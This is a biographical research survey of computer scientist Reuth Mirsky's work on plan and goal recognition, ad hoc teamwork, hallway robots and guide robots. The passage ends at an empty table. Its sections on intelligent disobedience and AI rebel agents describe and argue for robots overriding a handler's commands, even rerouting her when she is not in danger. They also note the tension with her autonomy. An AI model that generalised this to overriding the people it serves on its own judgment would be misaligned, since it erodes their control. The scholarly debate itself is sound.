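# Reuth Mirsky: career and research, from plan recognition to robots that can refuse an instruction

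## Ben-Gurion University, to 2019: working out what a person is trying to do

Reuth Mirsky is a computer scientist who works on artificial agents that infer what people are trying to do and cooperate with them. According to her CV, she was a doctoral student at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Be'er Sheva, Israel, from 2014 to 2019, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Texas at Austin until 2022, and a senior lecturer (the Israeli counterpart of an assistant professor) at Bar-Ilan University until 2024. Since then she has been an assistant professor at Tufts University in the United States. Mirsky writes on her website that her long-term goal is a robot that can guide people with visual impairments. Such a robot would need to work out what a person is trying to do by watching them act, which was the subject of her doctoral work.

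In *SLIM* (2017), Mirsky and her doctoral supervisor, Ya'akov (Kobi) Gal, use a kitchen example to distinguish *goal recognition* from *plan recognition*. When someone takes out flour and sugar, a goal recognition program labels the activity as baking, baking a cake or baking a chocolate cake, depending on how specific its list of goals is. A plan recognition program must also work out the steps that lead to the goal, including those still to come. If something goes wrong, a goal recogniser can only change its label from baking a cake to failing to bake one, while a plan recogniser can help the cook before the cake is ruined.

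To do this, the program needs a *plan library*, a stored description of how goals break down into actions. It consists of basic actions (pour flour, crack an egg), complex actions (make batter, bake a cake), a subset of the complex actions that count as goals, and a set of rules. Each rule replaces one complex action with a list of smaller ones and sets any order they must follow. The cook must make the batter before baking it, but can add the flour and sugar in either order. A plan is a tree with a goal at its root and the observed actions among its leaves, with placeholders for steps the cook has not reached yet. A *hypothesis* is a set of these trees that together account for every action observed so far, with each action belonging to only one tree. Flour and sugar fit a hypothesis with one tree for a chocolate cake, another with one tree for a red velvet cake, and a third with two trees,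 where the flour is for bread and the sugar is for coffee.

All of this starts from a clean list of actions. Getting action labels from noisy sensor data such as video is a separate problem, called activity recognition in *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026).

Mirsky earned all three degrees at Ben-Gurion: a B.Sc. in computer science (2008–2011), then an M.Sc. (2012–2014) and a Ph.D. (2014–2019) in software and information systems engineering, both under Gal. Her master's thesis was on online plan recognition in exploratory environments, and she continued the subject in her doctoral thesis, *Plan Recognition in Exploratory Settings* (2019). She signed her earliest papers R. Dekel, so a search for Mirsky misses them. They include a 2013 conference paper with Uzan and Gal and a 2014 workshop paper with Gal. The workshop paper, *On-line plan recognition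 in Exploratory Learning Environments*, introduced the first version of CRADLE, the pruning algorithm described below.

### Why exploratory software is hard

An exploratory domain is a setting where people try things out, make mistakes and switch between activities. Gal, Reddy and colleagues (2011) had already set out the recognition problem for such settings, using software for teaching statistics. Mirsky worked mainly with two programs, VirtualLabs and TinkerPlots. VirtualLabs simulates a chemistry bench, and in one exercise students get four unknown substances, A to D, and must find out which of them react. Most students mix them in pairs. Others pour all four into one flask, which is enough because whatever did not react is still there afterwards. A student who has just mixed A with B could be following either method. TinkerPlots teaches statistics to children in grades 4 to 8, who might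 build a model of four shuffled letter cards and estimate how often they spell ROSA.

In 24 TinkerPlots sessions that Mirsky studied, about 9 of the 28 actions in an average session were not part of any solution. Students also leave an activity and return to it later, so a new action may continue any unfinished plan in any hypothesis, or start a new plan. The number of hypotheses therefore grows quickly, and in VirtualLabs it averaged 11,759 after only seven actions.

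Earlier work, including Mirsky's 2013 paper, avoided part of the difficulty by analyzing the student's actions offline, after the student had finished. A program that helps during the lesson must run online, so it also has to keep track of every way the student might continue. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. In *Plan Recognition in Exploratory Domains*, Mirsky (2016) split her thesis into three tasks: inferring the user's activity, choosing between hypotheses that fit equally well, and providing support that adapts to the user.

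### CRADLE: pruning the hypotheses

The standard to beat was PHATT, the Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker, which Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman published in 2009. PHATT keeps every hypothesis that fits. Mirsky, Gal and Shieber (2017), in *CRADLE*, kept PHATT's basic procedure and added pruning. (Stuart Shieber is a computer scientist at Harvard. The name stands for Cumulative Recognition of Activities and Decreasing Load of Explanations, and also refers to the cradle in which gold miners washed soil until only nuggets remained.)

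In VirtualLabs the only basic action is a pour from one flask into another. Suppose a student has poured from flask 1 into 2, from 6 into 3 and from 5 into 4. One hypothesis contains two plans: the student is filling flask 2, partly by way of flask 4, and is separately filling flask 3. Now the student pours from 7 into 3. CRADLE first tries to fit this pour into an open step of an existing plan, checking that the flasks and the order agree with the rules. Then it tries the pour as the beginning of a new plan. One hypothesis has become five. At this point four filters come in:

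- The age filter discards a hypothesis if new actions have gone a set number of steps without extending any of its existing plans.
- The frontier filter discards hypotheses with more open steps than average.
- The size filter discards hypotheses with more separate plans than average.
- The probability filter discards hypotheses that are less probable than average.

In the example, the size filter removes three of the five. When an action fits nowhere, CRADLE treats it as a possible mistake and keeps hypotheses that leave it out. The filters can remove the true hypothesis, so the argument for CRADLE depends on its results.

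The VirtualLabs test used 35 student logs of 4 to 211 actions and a limit of 100 seconds of computing time. PHATT, extended to handle flasks, finished no more than 30% of the logs. On one log, it had over 10,000 hypotheses after eight actions. With the age filter or the size filter, CRADLE finished almost all the logs in under 10 seconds. With the probability filter, it never got past 13 actions, because the hypotheses had such similar probabilities that the filter could remove few of them. All four filters together were no faster on average than the best one alone.

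Because a fast program can still settle on the wrong hypothesis, researchers in chemistry education compared the two programs' output without knowing which program had produced it. They rated CRADLE's hypothesis at least as good as PHATT's in 100 of 105 judgements, and better in 64. These judgements cover only the opening of each session, because Mirsky and colleagues had to cut the logs to a length that PHATT could process. In the five cases where the experts preferred PHATT's hypothesis, the student had begun with a plan and then abandoned it. Exploratory software invites such false starts, and in these cases CRADLE had discarded the correct hypothesis after the second action.

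The handling of mistakes could be tested in TinkerPlots but not in VirtualLabs, where any pour can count as the start of a new plan. CRADLE finished 23 of the 24 TinkerPlots logs, in about 43 seconds on average, while PHATT finished 2. A single expert confirmed 22 of CRADLE's 24 hypotheses. A third test used artificial data from the makers of DOPLAR, a rival recogniser that prunes by probability alone. CRADLE's average squared error in predicting the goal was 0.04, against 0.32 for DOPLAR, and its prediction was perfect in 42 of 50 cases.

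### SLIM, and a comparison of recognisers

Like PHATT, CRADLE still builds each hypothesis all the way up to a goal, which is wasteful early on. When a baker takes out eggs, the baker will reach for the whisk next whatever the cake, yet PHATT keeps a separate tree for every recipe in the library. SLIM (Semi-Lazy Inference Mechanism), which Mirsky and Gal presented at a conference in 2016, puts off choosing a goal.

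For each new action, SLIM builds only a fragment, a tree one level deep, which might show that some eggs are part of making batter. It then looks for ways to attach the fragment to its existing plans. The action may fill an open step directly, or the fragment may fit below an open step. The fragment and an existing plan may also be siblings under a larger activity, which SLIM then adds above them. Otherwise, the fragment may stand alone for now. For example, suppose goal X needs A, B and C, with A before B. After observing A and then C, SLIM holds one hypothesis with two separate fragments and another in which both sit under X with a gap for B. When B arrives, it can fill the gap. SLIM time-stamps each fragment so that later joins respect the required order.

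This bottom-up pass may never identify a goal. If the goal is needed, a top-down pass runs PHATT on the most probable hypotheses, with fragments in place of actions. Some uses don't require the goal right away. In Mirsky and Gal's example, a defender against a slow computer intrusion needs to know which local technique the attacker is using now more than the attacker's final goal.

The analysis compares how many ways PHATT and SLIM can attach one new action. Let *w* be the number of open steps, *b* the largest number of alternative rules for an action, and *h* the depth of the plans. The number grows as (*w* × *b*)^*h* for PHATT and as (*w* × *b*)^log(*h* + *w*) for SLIM. In theory, SLIM has the advantage only when plans are deep compared with the logarithm of the number of open steps. In an experiment on 100 artificial problems of nine actions each, SLIM considered about a tenth as many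 combinations as PHATT. The time saving was smaller. By the ninth action, SLIM's bottom-up pass took 4.45 seconds and PHATT took 9.48. Working out the goals for the 100 most probable hypotheses added no significant delay. But SLIM had at least as many hypotheses as PHATT, and their number still grew exponentially. Mirsky and Gal did not try SLIM on student logs.

They also left out an obvious competitor, SBR, by Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, because translating the test problems into its format would have required 2^24 rules. Such omissions were common in the field. Each group wrote plan libraries in its own way, and few algorithms were ever compared on the same problem. Mirsky later worked on this with Kaminka, first in a 2018 workshop paper and then in a 2022 journal article, Mirsky, Galun and colleagues' *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries*. The article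 defines a common format and runs PHATT and SBR on the same generated problems.

SBR lays out the entire library once, as a single graph, and then only marks where each action could fit. It was slow to set up, but it processed actions in about a tenth of the time PHATT took. However, the version tested cannot follow a person who starts a second plan and then goes back to the first. Mirsky and colleagues met such cases in only 62 of 1,091 runs and excluded them from the timings. Students in a virtual lab probably do this far more often than the generated problems suggest, so PHATT's slower method may be the only usable one for them. The comparison also led to a faster version of PHATT, which stores the partial trees for each action instead of rebuilding them every time. This cut its running time by up to 80% on complex libraries.

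### Sequential plan recognition: asking the person

A program that cannot tell which of two hypotheses is right can also ask questions. *Sequential Plan Recognition* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this with few questions. Roni Stern and Meir Kalech, both at Ben-Gurion, joined Mirsky and Gal for this work. It borrows from fault diagnosis, where an engineer chooses the next test to narrow down what is broken.

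The algorithm queries the student about a single plan, such as mixing all four substances in one flask, and updates the whole set of hypotheses after each answer. Having the student write out a whole plan takes a long time and can easily lead to errors. If the student is instead asked whether one complete hypothesis is right, a "no" rules out very little, since thousands of others remain.

If the answer is no, the algorithm discards every hypothesis that contains the plan in question or a more detailed version of it. A yes is harder to process because the plans are unfinished. Suppose a cook confirms a plan to make a cake with chocolate batter, which leaves the icing undecided. Another hypothesis has a cake with chocolate icing but leaves the batter undecided. It doesn't contain the plan she confirmed, but it may still be right, since the finished cake could have both. So after a yes, the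 algorithm keeps every hypothesis with a plan that could be completed in the same way as the confirmed one. Mirsky and colleagues prove that under this rule the process never discards a hypothesis that can still be completed as the true one. The proof assumes that the recogniser began with all the possible hypotheses and that the answers are correct, which may not hold for a confused student.

Which plan should the question be about? The best of the policies they tried uses *information gain*, the expected drop in uncertainty. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. For each candidate plan the algorithm computes

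P(yes) × entropy after a yes + P(no) × entropy after a no

and asks about the plan for which this sum is smallest.

In an example with invented numbers, four hypotheses are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. We assume for simplicity that a yes answer leaves only the hypotheses that contain the plan.

- *A plan found in two of the four.* Either answer leaves two hypotheses, or 1 bit. The gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.
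- *A plan found in only one.* A yes has probability ¼ and settles everything. A no has probability ¾ and leaves three hypotheses, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The expected remainder is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, and the gain about 0.81 bits.

The first question is better, although the second could identify the correct hypothesis immediately. Asking about a plan found in all four hypotheses would not help narrow them down.

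The tests used the 35 VirtualLabs logs, in which experts had marked the correct hypothesis, and 100 artificial problems. PHATT supplied the initial hypotheses. The competing policies were to ask about a plan from the most probable hypothesis, to ask about the plan with the highest total probability, and to ask at random. These are the averages for VirtualLabs:

| Actions observed | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
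|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses at the start | 19 | 83 | 363 | 2,011 | 11,759 |
| Questions needed, by information gain | 7.6 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| Questions needed, most probable plan | 8.2 | 11.2 | 14.7 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Questions needed, at random | 9.5 | 14.9 | 24.0 | 36.3 | 27.8 |

The drop in the last row is odd, since the number of hypotheses rises almost sixfold, but with 35 logs it may be noise. Choosing questions by information gain worked best throughout, though asking about the most probable plan needed at most about one more question. In VirtualLabs the process usually ended with a single hypothesis. On the artificial problems about 30% of the hypotheses remained no matter how many questions the algorithm asked, apparently because nothing in those problems could distinguish them.

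Eighteen questions after seven actions is far more than a student would put up with, but it is hard to do much better. Even if every question halved the number of hypotheses, it would take 13 or 14 questions to get from 11,759 equally likely hypotheses to one. The more practical result is that information gain removed significantly more hypotheses than the other policies over the first five questions. Trying the questions on real students was planned for later. A longer journal version, *Sequential plan recognition* (2018), adds an analysis of how much computation the method needs.

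### Other work, the textbook and honours

Mirsky also tried plan recognition outside teaching. In *Session Analysis using Plan Recognition* (2017), written with Gal and David Tolpin, the observed actions are those of a customer using an online account, who opens the home page, logs in, adds a name, logs in again and adds credit. One hypothesis is that these actions belong to three plans: a purchase that the customer began and dropped, a completed addition to the account, and an incomplete addition. In 2019 she published work on recognising the goals of computer attackers.

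*Plan recognition design* changes the setting rather than the recogniser, so that people with different aims start to act differently sooner. Sarah Keren and colleagues introduced the idea for goals in 2014. Mirsky, Gal, Stern and Kalech extended it to plan libraries in a 2019 article, *Goal and Plan Recognition Design for Plan Libraries* (listed in Webis' *Reuth Mirsky*).

Mirsky wrote the textbook *Introduction to Symbolic Plan and Goal Recognition* (2021) with Keren, now at the Technion in Haifa, and Geib, the co-author of PHATT. The book is limited to symbolic methods, which use explicit models of actions and goals, whereas in Mirsky's later work at Bar-Ilan programs learn to recognise goals from experience. From 2017 to 2021 she also co-organised the yearly workshops on plan, activity and intent recognition (PAIR) at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial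 Intelligence. She, Keren and Geib taught a PAIR tutorial at the same conference in 2026.

Her department at Ben-Gurion gave her its Ph.D. award for research achievements in 2016. In 2017 she received the Israeli science ministry's award for leading applied research. That year she also received the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Foundation's postdoctoral award for women in mathematical and computing sciences. Schmidt Sciences' page *Reuth Mirsky* lists it as the Israeli Women's Postdoctoral Award.

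## University of Texas at Austin, 2019–2022: new teammates and the guide robot

As a doctoral student, Mirsky wrote programs that observed a person and inferred their plan but had no task of their own. She began working on programs that did have their own tasks in Austin, where she joined the research group of Peter Stone, who also directs the American arm of Sony AI. On a research poster from these years, she called plan recognition a key step in collaborating with another agent. Alongside her doctoral work, she listed two new subjects, robots that share hallways with people and teamwork between strangers. In 2020 the University of California, Berkeley, named her a Rising Star in EECS (electrical engineering and computer science).

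### Teamwork without preparation

*Ad hoc teamwork* is cooperation between teammates who have not coordinated in advance. In 2010, Stone, Gal Kaminka and two colleagues posed the formal challenge of creating an agent that works well with teammates it has never met, on a task to which they can all contribute.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) uses a soccer match between strangers to explain the three assumptions behind ad hoc teamwork. The players can't assign roles or practise together before the match. No player can change how the others play, although a good pass may influence what they do next. Everyone wants the team to win, even if a striker also has a bonus for scoring. The common method of training a whole team of agents together breaks the first assumption, and agents trained this way often play badly with strangers.

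The survey divides the agent's work into four parts: representing what it knows, modelling its teammates, choosing actions and adapting when something changes. Three of its authors, Mohan Sridharan, Stefano Albrecht and Stone, led a project on ad hoc collaboration. Mirsky had helped write the project's grant application in 2019.

### When a question is worth its cost

Strangers often share a language, and robots may too, but most researchers in this area assumed that teammates could not talk to each other. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Mirsky, Macke and colleagues (2020) studied when an agent should ask a teammate a question. They had in mind a hospital robot that fetches tools for a physician, who will answer an occasional question but would rather not be distracted. The program in Mirsky's earlier work on sequential plan recognition only had to ask as few questions as possible, while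 the hospital robot also has to do its own job.

They turned this into a game on a grid. One agent, the worker, walks to a workstation. The other, the fetcher, has to pick up the right tool for that station from a toolbox and bring it there, without knowing which station it is. Each agent can move one square per time step. If the fetcher asks a question, the worker has to stop and answer, so both lose a step. The worker always answers truthfully and takes a shortest route.

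The fetcher could ask at the very beginning, but the worker's route will often give the answer for free. To find a better moment, take two stations that might be the goal. Let *W* be the largest number of steps for which the worker's shortest routes to the two stations can be identical, and let *F* be the same number for the fetcher. (Both are cases of *worst case distinctiveness*, a measure from Keren and colleagues' work on goal recognition design.) Mirsky and colleagues then define three periods:

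- The *zone of information* is every step up to *W*. After that, the worker's route has already ruled out one of the two stations.
- The *zone of branching* is every step from *F* onwards. Before that, the fetcher would do the same thing whatever the answer was.
- The *zone of querying* is the overlap, from *F* to *W*. If *F* is larger than *W*, there is no overlap and no reason to ask about these two stations.

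Their example has three stations. The fetcher needs six steps to reach the toolbox, and only there does it matter which tool it needs.

| Stations | Worker's route may be ambiguous until step (*W*) | Fetcher has to choose from step (*F*) | Zone of querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 6 | steps 6 to 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 6 | none |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 6 | none |

Suppose the worker is going to station 1 by the most ambiguous route. For the first five steps, the fetcher walks towards the toolbox. At step 6, the worker's route has ruled out station 3, but stations 1 and 2 are both possible. The fetcher asks whether the goal is station 1, loses one step and takes the right tool. If it didn't ask, it might have to wait at the toolbox until the worker's route became clear after step 9. Asking at step 1 would also have lost one step, but on many other routes the worker turns towards one station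 before step 6, so the fetcher wouldn't need to ask.

Mirsky and colleagues checked this for every shortest route the worker could take. On average, the fetcher finished soonest if it asked at step 6. Never asking was better when the worker happened to take a revealing route, but in the worst case it led to a long wait. When the goal was station 3, asking never helped.

For larger problems, their algorithm considers questions of the form "Is your goal one of these stations?" and asks as soon as the zone of querying opens for any of them. They tested it in 100 random layouts, each with 400 stations on a 50-by-50 grid. Every question covered half of the stations that could still be the goal. They compared the algorithm with fetchers that never asked and with fetchers that asked once or repeatedly, starting at either the first step or a random step.

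A fetcher that already knew the goal would have needed 65 steps on average. The best version of the algorithm, which kept asking until it knew the goal, needed 3.65 more steps. The best competing algorithm needed 7.25 more, and the difference between the two was statistically significant.

But the saving depends on the kind of question. Mirsky and colleagues left out "What is your goal?" because it always reveals the goal in a single step. A fetcher that could ask it would need fewer than 3.65 extra steps, even without a theory of when to ask. The method is therefore useful when answers carry little information or asking takes many steps. The tests also used a simulated worker that never hesitates, takes a detour or misunderstands a question.

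Another weakness is that the zones depend on the worst case, which may be rare. A worker whose route could stay ambiguous for nine steps may usually reveal its goal after three. In *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021) instead used the expected number of steps until the worker took an action that fit only one of two goals. Their fetcher asked only if the expected saving was greater than the penalty for asking. It could choose what to ask as well as when, and it clearly beat simpler rules when longer questions carried larger penalties.

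### Signals in a hallway

Robots can also give information about their own plans. In Stone's department, mobile robots travelled around the computer science building as part of a project called Building-Wide Intelligence. They often met people in hallways, and both would stop in front of each other. People usually avoid this because they look where they are about to walk, and others notice. Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions*, tested whether a robot could use the same signal. (Justin Hart and colleagues had posted a first version, *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019), in Mirsky's first year at Austin.)

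They began by studying people. Two of the researchers practised looking one way while walking the other, then walked straight towards pedestrians in a university hallway. A third recorded a conflict whenever a researcher and a pedestrian bumped into or brushed against each other, or had to sidestep after getting in each other's way.

| Where the researcher looked | Encounters | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
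| The way she was going | 60 | 15 (25%) |
| The opposite way | 85 | 41 (48%) |
| At her phone | 75 | 21 (28%) |

A misleading look almost doubled the rate of conflicts. Hart and colleagues had also expected the phone to cause more conflicts, but it made little difference, perhaps because people take extra care around someone who isn't looking. The labels of two comparisons in their statistical analysis seem to be swapped, because the analysis shows a significant difference between looking ahead and looking at a phone, even though the counts for those are nearly equal. The walkers and the observer also knew what the study was meant to show, which could have affected how the walkers moved and what the observer counted as a conflict.

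For the robot experiment, the team built a hallway 17.5 metres long and 1.85 metres wide out of office partitions. A participant and a robot started at opposite ends, both centred between the walls. When they were 4 metres apart, the robot signalled that it was going to move to its left, using either a blinking LED strip, like a car's turn signal, or an animated head on a screen that turned to face left. The robot began to move over when they were 2.75 metres apart, which was too late for most people to react to the movement itself. If the two came within 1 metre of each other, the robot stopped and the researchers counted a conflict.

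The robot always went left because North Americans usually keep to the right, so a participant who didn't understand the signal would probably end up in its way. In an earlier pilot study, the robot gave no signal and every encounter ended in conflict. Each participant walked the hallway only once because the group had previously found that people learn what the lights mean after seeing them in use.

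All 11 participants who saw the lights came into conflict with the robot, compared with 8 of the 16 who saw the head. The turn signal was therefore no better than no signal, while the head prevented half of the conflicts without participants being told what it meant. Hart and colleagues suggest that a physical head might have worked better, because a face on a flat screen can seem to look at the viewer wherever the viewer stands.

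The samples were small, partly because the researchers had to exclude 11 of their 38 recruits after software failures or departures from the procedure. They also took the screen off the robot when they tested the lights, so some of the difference could come from the presence of a face rather than the direction it turned. A head that kept facing forwards would have been a useful comparison.

Mirsky also worked with Ashish Deshpande, who studies exoskeletons, wearable robots that move with the body. In 2020 she helped Deshpande and Stone write a successful grant application on using exoskeletons to train people's movements. A learning algorithm would design the sequence of exercises. Mirsky lists several joint papers from this work, published between 2021 and 2023, on how to measure a person's skill and how movement changes as the wearer learns.

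### The seeing-eye robot

A guide robot would need to combine most of these abilities. According to her CV, Mirsky raised puppies for the Israel Guide Dog Center in 2007–2008. From 2020 she gave public talks titled "Constructing a Seeing-eye Robot", including one in 2021 for an Australian association for orientation and mobility. That May, in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) invited other researchers to build a robot that could do at least everything a guide dog does.

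Mirsky and Stone begin their case for a guide robot with the shortage of guide dogs. More than a million people in the United States are blind, but only about 2% of blind people work with guide dogs. Breeding, raising, training and placing one dog costs over $50,000 and takes up to two years, and the dog then works for less than ten years. It also needs daily walks in all weathers. A robot could help people who can't afford or look after a dog, if it costs much less. They concede that a robot with the necessary abilities would not be cheap.

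Susumu Tachi and Kiyoshi Komoriya had already described a robotic guide dog in 1984, including a way for it to disobey when there was an obstacle ahead. Later inventions such as smart canes and phone apps can warn people but can't physically stop them. Mirsky and Stone want a robot that can overrule its user in certain dangerous situations. They concentrate on how it should make decisions and mostly leave its sensors and body to others.

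Guide dogs already refuse some instructions. "Hop up" tells a stopped dog to move forward, and dogs learn to ignore it if moving would be dangerous. This is called *intelligent disobedience*, which means refusing or overriding an instruction because following it would endanger the person or defeat their real aim. According to Mirsky and Stone, a smart wheelchair that never drives into a wall doesn't qualify, because it can stop without inferring where its user wants to go.

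They split the process into five steps. Suppose a handler (the person the dog or robot leads) wants to reach a shop across the road, with two crossings nearby. She says "hop up" without knowing that a car is coming.

1. Global objectives: the robot has standing objectives that apply on every walk. The one that matters here is to keep the handler safe. Others might be to behave predictably and to save battery power.
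2. Local objectives: the robot works out what the handler wants at the moment, which is to get to the shop. This can change during the walk, so the robot has to keep checking. Unlike a dog, it can ask her, but then it has to judge whether the question is worth the interruption, as the fetcher did.
3. Plan recognition: the robot works out how she means to get there, and in particular which of the two crossings she is heading for.
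4. Consistency check: the robot compares her instruction with the objectives and finds that stepping into the road now would put her in danger. If her plan merely seemed a poor way to reach the shop, the robot could talk to her first, and there might be no need to disobey.
5. Mediation: the robot decides what to do instead. It can wait for the car to pass, or lead her to the other crossing. It may also have to hold her back without hurting her. A slow drift off the sidewalk calls for a different response from a car at close range, and Mirsky and Stone cite Deshpande's exoskeleton research on controlling such forces.

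An emergency brake could respond to the car without the second and third steps. The robot needs those steps to then suggest the other crossing, which it can do only if it knows where she is going.

Mirsky and Stone built no robot and ran no experiments for this article, and they acknowledge that much was still missing. Plan recognition programs, including Mirsky's own CRADLE, were fast enough for closed settings where someone had defined the possible plans beforehand, but a street is not such a setting. They write that the robot should be "certain enough" about the objectives before it overrides a command, but they don't say how certain. In their own copy of the article, they also raise the question of how to rank competing objectives.

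Mirsky and Stone also raise two ethical problems. Once a robot can override its handler, its designers become accountable for the results, so they have to define its morals more precisely than Isaac Asimov did in his fictional laws of robotics. A care system should also support the autonomy of the person it serves, and disobeying her may conflict with that. Mirsky and Stone do not resolve this second problem, but their proposed measures of success favour restraint, since one of them is the share of conflicts that the robot settles without disobeying.

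### Rebel agents

Other researchers had already argued that AI systems should sometimes refuse. In *The AI Rebellion* (2017), Aha and Coman wrote that protest and refusal by AI agents can support ethics and safety, despite their bad reputation from science fiction. Coman and Aha developed the idea further in *AI Rebel Agents* (2018), which describes agents that can reject goals or plans they are given, or oppose the behaviour or attitudes of others.

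Mirsky and Stone did not cite this work in the Grand Challenge, but they took it up six months later in a workshop paper, *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (2021). The paper describes intelligent disobedience as a refinement of Coman and Aha's idea for robots that assist people. A rebel agent may act selfishly or disobey by accident because it misunderstood a command, whereas an intelligently disobedient robot acts for its handler's benefit, and its designers have given it the ability to disobey on purpose. It may disobey even when the handler is not in danger. For example, a smart cane could direct its user to another route because the one she chose is blocked.

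The comparison also exposed a gap in the five steps. Coman and Aha divide a rebellion into four stages: what leads up to it, the decision, the act and the aftermath. The five steps deal mostly with the first two. Mirsky and Stone accept that a guide robot also has to handle the later stages. If it takes a different route from the one the handler requested, it has to do so in a way she can understand and accept.

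## Bar-Ilan University, 2022–2024: learned goal recognition and robots among people

In 2022 Mirsky took her first faculty post, as a senior lecturer in computer science at Bar-Ilan University in Ramat Gan, near Tel Aviv. She taught introductory courses on AI and on human-robot interaction, a course on operating systems, and a seminar on goal and plan recognition. She also set up the Goal Optimization using Learning and Decision-Making (GOLD) lab, which is part of Bar-Ilan's robotics consortium. Its first students joined in 2022. On its website, the lab describes its members as "students, robots, AIs, and babies" and its subject as algorithms that make robots and virtual agents good teammates to people. Several papers with the lab's students came out after Mirsky moved to Tufts.

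### Recognising goals without a plan library

The recognisers from Mirsky's doctorate all needed a plan library, which an expert had to write by hand. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, offers a way to do without one. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, apply it before the program observes anyone. (Leonardo Amado and Felipe Meneguzzi worked at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, and Meneguzzi also at Aberdeen.)

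The program trains a separate learner for each candidate goal. A learner gets 100 points for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise. From these rewards it builds a *Q-function*, here a table that lists, for every action in every situation, the expected reward for taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. To recognise a goal, the program looks up the observed actions in every table and picks the goal whose table fits them best.

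For a small example, suppose a cook is standing in the middle of a row of five squares, with the fridge on the leftmost square and the stove on the rightmost. The cook takes two steps to the right. With fully trained tables, the values are:

| Observed step | Value if the goal is the stove | Value if the goal is the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| Right, from the middle square | 90 | 72.9 |
| Right again, to the stove | 100 | 65.6 |
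| Total | 190 | 138.5 |

The stove has the higher total. The steps still have some value in the fridge table because the cook could turn round, but each one makes the way back longer. If the cook had first stepped left by mistake and come back, the gap would be narrower, but the stove would still have the higher total, 343.9 against 309.5 for the fridge.

Amado and colleagues call this sum MaxUtil. They also tried two other measures. KL-divergence converts each table into the probabilities of choosing each action and calculates how far the observed actions depart from them. Divergence point finds the first observed action with a probability of 10% or less under a given goal. This measure comes from Mirsky's work with Macke and Stone on when to question a teammate.

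The program needs a list of situations and actions, somewhere to practise, and a way to tell when it has reached each goal, but nobody has to write down how a goal breaks down into steps. It outputs only a goal, whereas CRADLE also worked out the plan.

The tests used three domains: stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and walking across a grid (SkGrid). Each domain had ten problems with four similar goals. Each problem came in seven versions, five with between 10% and 100% of the actions visible and two with a detour added, which makes 210 problems. The learners had only 500 practice runs per goal, since 30,000 runs made little difference. The baseline was a recogniser that Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner published in 2010, which runs a planning program for each goal during recognition. These are the average accuracies:

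| Method | Blocks | Hanoi | SkGrid | Blocks, with detour | Hanoi, with detour | SkGrid, with detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxUtil | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| KL-divergence | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Divergence point | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Ramírez and Geffner | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

These accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because they include credit for each wrong goal that the program rejects. Picking one of the four goals at random would score about 0.63. Ties also lower the score, and the planning-based recogniser often returned several goals when it couldn't separate them. Without detours, its answers included the true goal in 92% of the Blocks problems, 100% of the Hanoi problems and 98% of the SkGrid problems, compared with 94%, 90% and 88% for KL-divergence. A robot that can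 ask its partner a question might do better with a short list that contains the right goal than with a single guess.

Training a learner for every goal takes more computing than running a planner for every goal, but the program does it in advance. Recognition is then little more than looking up values. The drawback is that a new goal has no table, so the program has to train another learner before it can recognise that goal.

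### GRAML: adapting to new goals

A kitchen robot would face this problem whenever someone added a recipe to the book. Mirsky supervised a 2023 honours thesis on changing goals by two Bar-Ilan undergraduates, Matan Shamir and Osher Elhadad, and both joined the GOLD lab. In *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025) divide the task into three phases: learning the environment, adapting to a new set of goals, and recognising which of those goals someone is pursuing. They also released free software for comparing recognisers on such problems.

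Amado and colleagues' program, GRAQL, trains in the second phase. So does DRACO, a later recogniser that Ben Nageris, another student in the lab, developed with Meneguzzi and Mirsky. DRACO can also handle continuous movement, such as steering a car. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) moves most of the training into the first phase, before the goals are known. The name stands for Goal Recognition As Metric Learning, where a metric is a measure of distance.

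GRAML is a neural network that turns a sequence of observed actions into a list of numbers. In training, it processes pairs of sequences from simulated agents. Some pairs lead to the same goal and others to different goals. If *d* is the sum of the differences between the two lists, the similarity of the sequences is

e^(−*d*)

which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. Training pushes the similarity towards 1 for pairs with the same goal and towards 0 for the rest. With invented numbers, the lists (0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.4) have a distance of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.82. If the second list were (1.2, 1.5), the distance would be 2 and the similarity 0.14.

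GRAML can add a goal from a single example of an agent reaching it. It compares the behavior it observes with the examples for each goal and picks the goal with the highest average similarity. GRAML has two versions. In BG-GRAML, a human expert or a planning program supplies the examples, while in GC-GRAML, an agent that has already learned to pursue many goals generates them.

Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML on about 200 problems in each of six simulated environments: two grid mazes, two mazes with continuous movement, a car that has to park, and a robot arm that has to reach a point. The table gives GRAML's accuracy first and its competitor's second, with the results for each pair of mazes averaged.

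| Environment | Programs compared | First 30% of actions | First 50% | First 70% | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
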